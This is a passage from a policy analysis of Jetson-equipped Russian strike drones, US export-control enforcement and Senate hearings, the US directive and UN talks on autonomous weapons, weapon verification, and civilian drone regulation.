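The same drone contained at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them from US companies. A Geran-5 from September had 81 American parts out of 115. In the older Geran-2, Chinese parts made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics by May 2026. Russia seems to start a new design with the American parts its engineers know and replace some of them later. This suggests that successfully blocking Jetsons would hurt a new weapon more than an established one. However, these counts do not show which parts the drone needs to fly.

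### Few fines, and small ones

BIS has imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia since January 2025, according to a tabulation by the law firm Gibson Dunn that YAC News cites. The penalties total $5.6 million, and two of the six cases also involved China. In the same period, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million and Cadence Design Systems $95 million over exports to China, together 62 times the total for Russia.

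Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the bureau's penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025. The 2025 Cadence fine is 17 times everything BIS collected over Russia in nearly two years, so the rise is weak evidence of tougher enforcement on Russia.

Other parts of the government have pulled back. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded KleptoCapture, its task force for sanctions and export cases against Russia. BIS added no one to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers, for over a year until 25 November 2026, when it listed seven companies that it accused of diverting advanced computing chips. BIS said in June that it uses the list and its other tools every day.

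The Entity List exists for the foreign companies that usually make the illegal sales, but it did not change while American parts with 2026 date codes were arriving in Russia. The small totals could in principle mean that few American companies break the rules, but that would not explain the unchanged list. Ukraine also has a backlog, with prosecutors having catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components in Russian weapons and sent 28 requests for legal help to other governments.

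### From Zaporizhzhia to the Senate

After *The New York Times* reported on the Zaporizhzhia strike in August, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, demanded that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testify. In *Senator Warren Statement on Reports*, she said the allegations raised serious questions about whether Nvidia was doing what was needed to keep its technology from adversaries, and urged Congress to pass bipartisan bills protecting "our most advanced technologies".

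Nvidia had responded to the report by saying that it cannot track the modules after sale, but it did not explain what it checks before a sale. Warren's remedy was for a different problem. The bills that she and other senators had asked the committee to take up in June were meant to stop advanced AI chips from reaching China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). A law that covered only Nvidia's most advanced products would not have applied to the drone's computer, a $399 board.

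The debate then shifted to China. In the autumn Nvidia faced a scandal over data-centre chips that reportedly reached China, much of it about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in other countries. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes the rule as temporary. The rule does not affect drones, because they carry their computers onboard.

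EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported on 30 November that US officials were weighing tighter export rules for the Jetson family. They had not decided which models to cover, if any, but Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin boards could be included.

The article is thin evidence because it names no official and cites no document, and a plan at that stage may come to nothing. It is about robots and does not mention drones or Russia. The purpose of a rule matters because one to slow Chinese robot makers would restrict the newest boards in China, while one to keep boards out of Russian drones would also have to cover older boards and every country the boards might pass through.

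On the same day, Nvidia announced more oversight of how its technology is sold, deployed and accessed. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, lists three new posts: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security. The board also set up a standing committee on export controls.

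Huang testified on 3 December as the only witness. The Senate Banking Committee's official notice of the hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, gave the subject as oversight of US export controls in general. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) opens with a statement by the chairman, Tim Scott, that dealt with China and did not mention Russia, drones or robots. Scott named smuggling and third-country intermediaries among the ways around the rules, and boards reach Russia by the same routes.

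Under questioning, Huang conceded to Scott that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. In his prepared statement, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them, as summarised in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

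Senator Chris Van Hollen cited a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware. Huang answered that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's data centres, compared the hardware there with what it had shipped, and found no evidence of diversion, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Asked about Megaspeed's affiliates, Huang said Nvidia was learning about them from media reports. If Nvidia did not know the affiliates of a customer that size, it is very unlikely to know who buys a few hundred Jetson boards from a distributor's customer. This supports both Nvidia's claim that it cannot track its boards and its critics' complaint that it does not look very hard.

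As of 6 December 2026, officials had announced no limit on Jetson boards beyond the existing ban on sales to Russia, but pressure for tighter rules is still growing. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senator Ruben Gallego told Huang that a coming change of leadership would bring "a lot more subpoena power". In EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says the scrutiny has made tighter limits on chip exports to China more likely. It is unclear whether those limits would cover small boards.

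### What any new control would run into

Russia has substitutes. Gerans already carry Raspberry Pi computers, and the Chinese camera found in a Geran-4 has built-in tracking software. According to EconoTimes, moving off the Jetson means revising software, adapting models and testing again, and Chinese alternatives may be slower. A slower computer may not be good enough for a robot that plans its own movements, but it usually is for a drone with one small detector. Even a perfect block on Jetsons would therefore probably delay Russia by some months of engineering, not take away the capability.

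The civilian market is far larger than Russia's needs. Nvidia counted more than 2 million developers on its robotics platform in 2025. At the reported peak of 10 AI Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia, Russia would use about 300 boards a month there, worth $120,000 at the list price.

Nvidia has also been selling Orin boards since 2022, and no rule can recall those already sold. Date codes on ordinary parts suggest that Russian factories rely on fresh supplies, so a cut in new sales would affect them fairly soon. But if a government spends months considering a rule in public, buyers have time to stock up.

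| Option | Chips from other countries | Civilian buyers affected | Boards already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | Still available | Very many, including laptop buyers | Hardly affected |
| Licences by buyer | Still available, after some rework | Few if BIS bars named firms, many if it covers whole countries | Only when resold across a border |
| Checks on resellers | Still available | Few | Covers stock still in warehouses |
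| Location lock in the board | More attractive to everyone | All | Only if owners install an update |
| Liability for makers | More attractive to cautious firms | Some, through refusals and prices | Depends on how the law treats old sales |

### Lowering the speed limit

A limit based on computing speed is easy to apply. An exporter can calculate from the data sheet whether a product needs a licence, and the rule covers new boards without anyone having to name them.

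To cover the Orin Nano Super, BIS would have to cut the threshold from 4,800 to about 270, and the AI chip in many new laptops scores higher than that. The old Jetson Nano scores 8 and can still run a small detector fast enough to keep up with a camera. A limit low enough to keep onboard vision off drones would therefore also cover the chips in phones, cars and security cameras. It would also give those markets to makers outside American control.

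A limit near 1,000 would be more practical. It would cover the AGX Orin and the AGX Thor, which are too expensive for most hobbyists, and could slow the heavier models that find an object from a written description. But it might have made no difference at Zaporizhzhia, because accounts of the wreckage identify a Jetson Orin, a name shared by boards scoring from below 270 to about 1,100.

### Licences by buyer

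BIS can restrict particular buyers instead of the product. When it adds a company to the Entity List, exporters need a licence to sell to that company. This punishes proven offenders without affecting the 2 million developers. But a listed trader can start again under a new name in days, while BIS recently went more than a year without adding anyone to the list.

The broader version would require a licence for every Jetson going to certain countries, such as those through which parts often reach Russia. Buyers would find this harder to evade by using a new company name, and BIS could refuse those who cannot explain what they need the boards for. But BIS handled roughly 40,000 licence applications a year in the early 2020s, and if 1 percent of Nvidia's developers needed one licence a year, that would add 20,000 applications. An exemption for small orders would spare students and hobbyists,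 but buyers could also use it to get the 300 boards a month for Zaporizhzhia through a few dozen small orders.

EconoTimes' point about rework also applies to civilian customers. A Chinese company that builds warehouse robots on the Jetson would have to rewrite its software or wait for a licence, and would have a good reason to choose a Chinese chip next time. Huang made this argument about chips in general in May 2025, when he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition strengthens them abroad. Nvidia earns money from sales to China, which is a reason to treat his argument with caution but doesn't refute it.

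### Checks on the companies in between

Distributors are better placed than Nvidia to notice a strange order, such as one for 500 boards from a new trading firm with no website. A rule could require them to verify buyers, keep records and contractually require the resellers they supply to do the same.

If each of the four sellers in a chain catches a diverted order half the time, one order in 16 gets through. The last two sellers probably know where the goods are going, so it is more realistic to count only the first two, in which case one order in four gets through. The buyer can try another distributor, but each failure takes time and leaves a name for investigators to follow.

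Even imperfect checks raise the price of a Jetson, which matters more for small drones than for large ones. If middlemen charge three times the list price, a Jetson costs about $1,200. That is 3 percent of the price of a $35,000 Geran, an increase Russia would hardly notice. But suppose a $400 FPV drone hits 15 percent of the time without the board. Adding a board at the list price lowers the cost per hit only if the hit rate rises above 30 percent. With a $1,200 board, it has to rise above 60 percent. An army facing that price would buy a cheaper module, like the $70 one The Fourth Law makes, so the higher price would mostly lead small-drone makers to use other hardware.

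If sellers recorded each board's serial number and buyer, investigators who recovered a board from wreckage could trace it through each sale to the company that diverted it. Vlasiuk wants governments to prosecute those intermediaries, and prosecutors need this kind of evidence. Records would not stop a first shipment or help trace boards that nobody recorded, but they would put little burden on honest buyers.

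### Checks inside the board

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of chips that are already under export control. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That is precise enough to show that a chip in a Malaysian data centre is not in Beijing.

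Nvidia already monitors some of its large chips. AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026) reports that its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the new programme includes on-site checks after shipment. These methods suit expensive equipment that stays connected and sits in a few large buildings.

A board on a strike drone has none of these properties. The AI Molniya transmits nothing and receives no satellite signal, so it cannot answer a server or learn its position except from its camera. Nvidia could require boards to reconnect every month to keep working, but a board that connected in a third country would still work for the weeks it takes to reach a launch site. Such a lock would also stop legitimate machines that work offline, such as a farm robot in a valley with no signal. If it shut boards down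 near the front, it would ground any Ukrainian drones that used them too. Of all the options, this one places the largest burden on civilians and has the least effect on Russia.

### Making the makers answer for it

Vlasiuk also wants manufacturers to be responsible for their end users. At present BIS can fine a company for its own unlicensed export, even for an honest mistake. When somebody else resells the product abroad, the maker is normally liable only if it knew, or had good reason to know, where the product was going. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians took the question to court in Texas, suing Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser over components in Russian weapons.

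Stricter liability would give companies more reason to find out who buys their chips. Under the present test, prosecutors must prove what a maker knew, so a maker that asks its distributors few questions is harder to prosecute. Nvidia's data-centre programme shows that the company can investigate buyers more closely when the stakes are high enough, and a fine in proportion to the harm would make it worthwhile to do the same for small boards.

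Makers reply that the Jetson is a general-purpose computer, like a laptop, and that nobody can supervise the fourth resale of a $399 product. If the law held them liable anyway, they would probably stop selling to distributors in risky countries, and schools and small companies there would lose access along with the smugglers. Chinese makers, whom an American court cannot easily reach, would gain those customers.

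A narrower duty would avoid most of that. A company could be liable if it failed to check its direct customers, ignored a clear warning or kept supplying a distributor after investigators had traced recovered boards to it. Nvidia could meet this duty because it covers only Nvidia's own sales. But somebody would have to trace the boards and send the warnings, and BIS added no company to the Entity List for supplying Russia in the first eleven months of 2026.

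## Rules on who chooses the target: US policy and the UN talks

Chip controls apply to a Jetson in the same way whether a pilot picks the drone's target or the drone finds one by itself, but rules on autonomous weapons depend on that difference. The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. In Geneva, the 128 members of a UN weapons convention have worked for years on an international rule. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

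### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It binds only the US military.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The classification doesn't depend on how much of the flying the software does.

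Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". US officials have defended this as flexibility, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile while the planners of an air strike may have days. A commander can exercise judgement without approving each shot, by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

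The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. If it did, there would be little reason to define autonomous weapons and set up an approval process for them. A Defense Department official nevertheless said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The military must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. A drone without a radio would have to break off.

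Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed ones against sudden or massed attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

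The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have been through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so it is hard to judge how strict the process is. The 2023 update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

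On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest the department has published. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum.

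Others want the definitions to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening them because people keep confusing semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that links sensors to a strike as a weapon system itself. That would suit cheap drones, because new software can change who picks the target without any change to the aircraft.

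### Two drones under the directive

Under the directive, a drone with a tracking module is semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target and the drone then homes in on it. The tracking kits that the Pentagon paid Auterion to send to Ukraine fit this description, so they would need no senior review, even though nobody can call the drone off once the link fails.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft that loses its communications link must not select a target that no operator chose. If the chosen truck then disappears behind a building, the software may look for that truck again but may not switch to another. A small detector often cannot tell two similar trucks apart, so a design that followed this rule would have to give up on the truck after losing sight of it for more than a short time.

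A drone sent to search a stretch of road for any truck is autonomous, and the senior officials would have to approve it twice. An older type of weapon, the missile that finds its target only after launch, falls between these cases. The directive treats such a missile as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make the selected target likely to be the only one in view when the sensor switches on. Under that rule, the same drone and software could be semi-autonomous when a crew sends it to a lone fuel depot and autonomous over a city with a dozen similar fuel tanks.

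A drone can have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. US policy exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode designed to work autonomously. An update that added a search mode to a tracking drone should therefore trigger a review, even if crews were ordered never to use that mode.

### The text that states agreed in September

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, in separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

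Most of the discussion follows a two-part approach that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. A group of government experts turned this approach into a draft over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, as its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

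In March the Congressional Research Service noted that no international forum used an agreed definition of these weapons. The September report contains a working definition, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes. The definition covers a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without intervention by a human operator.

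Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair explained the group's understanding of this wording, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. On this reading, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the target, or a specific group of targets such as a particular formation. It falls inside if people name only a category and the software decides which objects within it to attack.

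| Drone | US directive | UN text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot locks on to a truck and software steers | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Not an autonomous weapon |
| The same drone with a search mode that crews do not use | Senior review | Probably an autonomous weapon, because it is capable of selecting targets |
| Drone searches a road for any truck | Autonomous, senior review unless waived | Autonomous weapon |
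| Drone attacks one truck in a column that a person picked out | Semi-autonomous | Not an autonomous weapon |

The Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to classify. If a planner picked the tanks at one petrol station and the software only chose among them, a lawyer could argue that the tanks were a specific group and the weapon falls outside both definitions. But according to the examiners, the software looked for types of object, which fits the UN's idea of a category better.

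The word "capable" also makes the definition hard to apply. Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, points out that the definition could cover sensors and computers merely because they might contribute to an attack by an autonomous weapon, and that states might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. It is also unclear how the word applies to a single drone. If "capable" refers to the software on board today, an update can change the drone's classification. If it includes software that the computer could easily run, nearly every guided drone in Ukraine is an autonomous weapon.

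During the last round of talks, one delegation objected to wording that would have required people to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. According to a United Nations transcript, it argued that the essential question was who determines the target. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away might not have met that requirement, because the pilot chooses the target but controls the time of impact only roughly.

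### What the two parts would do

One part of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, would ban autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use in line with the law of war. It would also ban any use in which the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. States later changed some of the draft.

The ban on types of weapon would cover very few drones. A Molniya that seeks propane tanks is not inherently indiscriminate, because an army could send it to an isolated fuel depot. The ban on certain uses comes closer to covering the Zaporizhzhia strike, because nobody could watch the forecourt through the drone's camera or call the drone off after launch.

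The other part sets rules for the remaining autonomous weapons. People should limit the types of target, the length of the mission, the area and the number of attacks. The system must not change its mission significantly without a person's involvement. Users should also be able to switch it off in time, "and/or" it should be able to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" means that a drone with no radio could meet this last requirement by carrying a timer.

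Limits on the area and duration of a drone's search can protect people even if the software doesn't improve. Suppose 10,000 vehicles are spread evenly over a city of 300 square kilometres, and a detector mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 200 metres wide searches about 3.3 square kilometres in ten minutes and passes about 110 vehicles. The chance that it flags at least one civilian vehicle is about 67 percent. If the search is limited to one minute, the drone passes about 11 vehicles and the chance falls to about 10 percent.

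The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for two more rules in its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

The other would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but states removed it. A petrol station is never military by nature, so the rule would have forbidden the Zaporizhzhia drone's attack even if the station had been fuelling army trucks that morning. It would also restrict both sides' attacks on supply roads, because a drone could not pick out civilian lorries that an army has pressed into service, though pilots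 could still attack them.

### The Review Conference

The UN General Assembly cannot write rules for the CCW, but its votes show how states lean. In November 2025 its disarmament committee, in which every member state has a vote, backed a resolution urging the Geneva group to complete its text with a view to negotiations. The committee vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted the resolution in December. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a resolution on the subject a year earlier.

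The CCW's members met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. This is a campaigners' count and includes undecided states, but even a much lower figure would far exceed the handful that voted no in New York.

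JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November the delegates instead told the expert group to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting ends whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

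The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But the question that most divides states remains unresolved, and in 2028 any state will again be able to block a binding text.

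Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW. A group of states did this in the 1990s after CCW members failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines, which led to the 1997 Ottawa treaty. States did the same with cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. Russia has said that taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive, and a treaty made that way would not bind it.

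### Existing law or a new treaty

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, such weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and each state should decide for itself how people control them. The United States preferred voluntary norms at the November conference.

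Turkey joined the September consensus only on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant human control. It also does not want the group's work ever to become the basis for a treaty. Turkey has a commercial stake in the issue because it makes the Kargu-2 and other armed drones for export.

China said it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to everyone. Britain also stressed keeping the consensus and the convention. Austria said another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. It also complained that a few delegations had made far-reaching last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone.

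The argument for relying on existing law is stronger than its critics allow. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution already forbid the worst things an autonomous drone could do. If the Zaporizhzhia station was a civilian object, the attack was unlawful even without a new treaty, and a state that breaks existing law may break a treaty too.

A specific rule would still change what a prosecutor has to prove. Existing law requires showing what the planner knew and intended about a particular station at a particular time. If the law limited autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, a drone programmed to attack propane tanks would itself be evidence of a breach. Clear rules also help armies that want to comply, because engineers can build a list of permitted targets into a weapon but cannot easily write code that judges whether harm is "excessive".

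Both sides use phrases that sound stricter than they are. Russia calls human control an important element of complying with the law, and Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human makes the decision to strike. But a person who launches a drone that then picks its own target has, in a sense, made that decision. Such wording is clear only if it specifies whether the person chose the object, the place or just the launch.

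### Restraint in a country under attack

Ukraine's official position fits the guidance modules it buys in large numbers, because a pilot picks each target. It fits less well with the weapons Ukraine has been testing in Crimea, which choose their own targets, unless launching the drone counts as the decision.

The argument for going further is that Ukraine is fighting a larger army, which has already fielded drones that pick their own targets. A Ukrainian drone that stops because nobody can confirm its target is wasted, and Ukraine has fewer pilots to spare than Russia. A rule that only one side follows could lead to more deaths on that side. For similar reasons, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the Ottawa treaty in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

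How much an army would lose by accepting limits depends on what they rule out. Lock-on already gets a drone through the last stretch of jamming, and neither the US directive nor the UN text would restrict it. Machine selection adds the most where the link fails before a pilot can see the target, or where an army has drones but no one to fly them. A ban on all machine selection would remove those gains.

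The limits the ICRC proposes would restrict armed forces much less than a total ban. Near the front, where civilians have mostly left, a drone limited to tanks, guns and radars inside a marked area would still have plenty to attack. The limits would rule out more attacks on supply roads far behind the front, where much of the traffic may be ordinary lorries, but a drone is also more likely to choose the wrong target there. Necessity is therefore a good argument against a total ban but a weak one against limits on place and type of target.

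Under the law of war, each side must meet its duties to civilians even if the other side does not. Ukraine also has a practical reason to keep to limits, since it relies on foreign governments to pay for many of its drones, and those governments would have to answer to their own voters for a strike on a bus.

### Checking a weapon whose software can change

Arms inspectors can count missiles and weigh chemicals, but they can't do the same with targeting software, which a technician can copy or delete in minutes. A drone that chooses its own targets can carry the same hardware as one aimed by a pilot, and new software can change a drone after delivery, as Auterion plans with its swarm update.

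The drafts leave each state to check its own weapons. Under the December 2025 text, governments review and test their weapons, investigate their own incidents, and choose whether to share what they learn. The July 2026 draft added that a weapon's operation should be traceable and explainable, but the army that used the weapon would still hold the evidence. Turkey said for the record in September that the text must not require anyone to share source code or training data.

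A drone's hardware can sometimes show that no pilot confirmed the target, because a drone with no antenna and no cable, like the AI Molniya, has no link to a pilot. But an antenna doesn't prove that a pilot chose the target, because a drone with a working link can also select targets on its own.

An inspector could check the software by its hash, a short string computed from a file. The hash changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, so a drone whose software has the same hash as the version testers examined is running the same software. The computer can also be set to refuse any program without the right digital signature. But the state that owns the drone normally holds the signing key, and it can approve a different program the day after the inspector leaves. Signatures work better between a supplier and a buyer. A supplier that kept the key could stop a customer from adding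 a search mode, though few armies at war would accept having to ask a foreign company before each update.

Buyers have the most leverage, because they can refuse to pay. Ukraine's September trial measured whether drones hit the vehicle, and a buyer could also measure whether they attack when no pilot has picked a target. Testers would cut the link before the pilot picks one, show the drone a suitable vehicle and see whether it attacks. If it never attacks in 59 such trials, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that it attacks in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because a drone that attacked 5 percent of the time would complete 59 trials without attacking only about once in 20 attempts. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 trials without an attack. Testers could run most of them on a bench by feeding recorded video to the drone's computer, but the result applies only to the software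 they tested.

Logs are easier to keep for a drone with a pilot. The ground station receives video until the link fails, so it can store the image in which the pilot selected the target, and the time. Fifteen minutes of video at 5 megabits a second takes about 560 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Ukraine's e-points already give units a reason to save footage. An army could use the recordings to check how long its pilots looked at a target before locking on.

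A drone that transmits nothing in flight destroys its own record when it explodes, but the mission file loaded before launch survives. It contains the route, the search area, the time limit and the list of objects to attack. A unit could send the file's hash to a higher headquarters before each launch, so that nobody could rewrite the orders undetected after a bad strike. Outsiders could check the file only if the headquarters were willing to hand it over, so this would help an army that wants to police itself far more than it would help them.

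Courts would have to rely largely on wreckage for evidence. If Russia launches 10 AI Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia and their charges fail as often as the ones Jajcay's team used, about one readable computer could land there each day, unless Russia encrypts the software or its booby traps work. An army would struggle to hide a forbidden mode on thousands of drones, though it might manage on a few.

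Area limits are the easiest for an outsider to check, because the point of impact is visible even if the drone's computer is destroyed. If an army publicly declared that its self-targeting drones operate only within 10 kilometres of the front, a strike by one of them 40 kilometres behind it would show that the drone left its area or that the declaration was false. An inspector would have to establish that no pilot was steering, but would not need the source code.

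## Civilian drone rules and drones that need no radio link

The US directive and the UN drafts apply to armies. Criminal groups that arm drones fall under aviation, radio and police law. Legislators wrote most of that law for ordinary civilian drones, assuming that each has an owner who wants to obey the rules, a known maker and a radio link to its pilot. The first assumption fails for any drone an attacker uses. Onboard vision mainly undermines the assumption of a radio link, because a drone that navigates by camera and steers itself can fly without one, as the AI Molniya does.

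### What each control assumes

| Control | United States | European Union | What it assumes | Does that hold for a drone that steers itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Drones over 250 grams, and any drone flown for business | Operators of drones of 250 grams or more, and of most lighter ones with cameras | A law-abiding owner | As well as for any other drone |
| Remote ID | Nearly all registered drones | Most classes of drone sold since 2024 | An owner who lets the drone broadcast | Yes, if the owner complies, since the broadcast needs no pilot |
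| No-fly software | Voluntary; DJI now warns instead of blocking | Makers must build zone warnings into most classes | A known maker and a pilot who heeds warnings | Only if the publisher of its software included the map |
| Limits on foreign drones | No approval for new models since December 2025, with exemptions | No general ban | A known maker and a finished product | For finished drones, but hardly for a general-purpose computer |
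| Police powers | Trained state and local police may detect and stop drones | Each member state decides | Often, a radio link to find or jam | Not for radio methods; yes for radar, microphones and nets |

Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that more than 1 million drones were on the US register in December 2024. The registration number on the airframe lets police trace a careless owner after a crash, whether a person or a program was steering, but it does not stop anyone from flying.

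Under Remote ID, a drone also broadcasts its identity and its current position, height and speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, usually with the position of the pilot's controller. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal. It needs no reply, so a delivery drone that flies itself can comply, but an attacker has no reason to. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, submitted to the US government for the Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) note that people with criminal intent are the least likely to broadcast.

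Whether a drone's software blocks flights in restricted areas depends on the maker. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest dronemaker, used to stop its drones from taking off near places such as major airports. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, after a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier. DJI argued that regulators, not a manufacturer, should decide where people fly, and that Remote ID now gave the authorities a way to enforce their rules. The announcement came four days after a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service.

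That collision shows that the blocks protected against people who meant no harm, like this drone's owner, who had flown it out of sight to look at the fire. Drones that navigate by camera can have the same blocks, since a drone that works out its position from pictures can compare it with a map of closed areas just as easily as one that uses satellites. But somebody has to install the map, and no maker does that for a drone that a group assembles itself.

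### Where a drone comes from

The newest American control depends on where a drone is made. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, added all foreign-made drones and critical drone parts to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. New models on the list cannot get the approval they need for sale, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Models that already had approval stayed on sale. The firm's *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions on Drones Indicate an Increased Focus* (Inman, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the rules have grown since.

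The FCC then issued a notice exempting drones on a list cleared by the Pentagon and parts that count as American products. In June 2026 the agency also let in new Chinese toy drones, after the Pentagon found that "unsophisticated, low-risk toys" lack the range, payload and sensors of other drones (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*).

In July the FCC took steps to restrict drones it had already approved. One proposal would end imports and sales of existing equipment from nine companies, including the farm drone maker XAG, though owners could keep flying what they have, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). The FCC also tentatively decided to ban "military-grade" foreign drones, including those that fly in swarms or carry infrared sensors, and extended some of its exemptions to January 2028, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US tentatively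 decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026). *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) lists lidar (a laser scanner), thermal cameras and aerosol systems as the features that would subject a DJI drone to the ban. DJI has sued over the original listing.

These features are a poor guide to which drones could steer themselves into a target. The cheapest Ukrainian guidance modules need a plain camera and a small computer, and neither is among the reported features. Some of the features that are reported have civilian uses, such as thermal cameras for finding lost hikers and aerosol systems for spraying crops.

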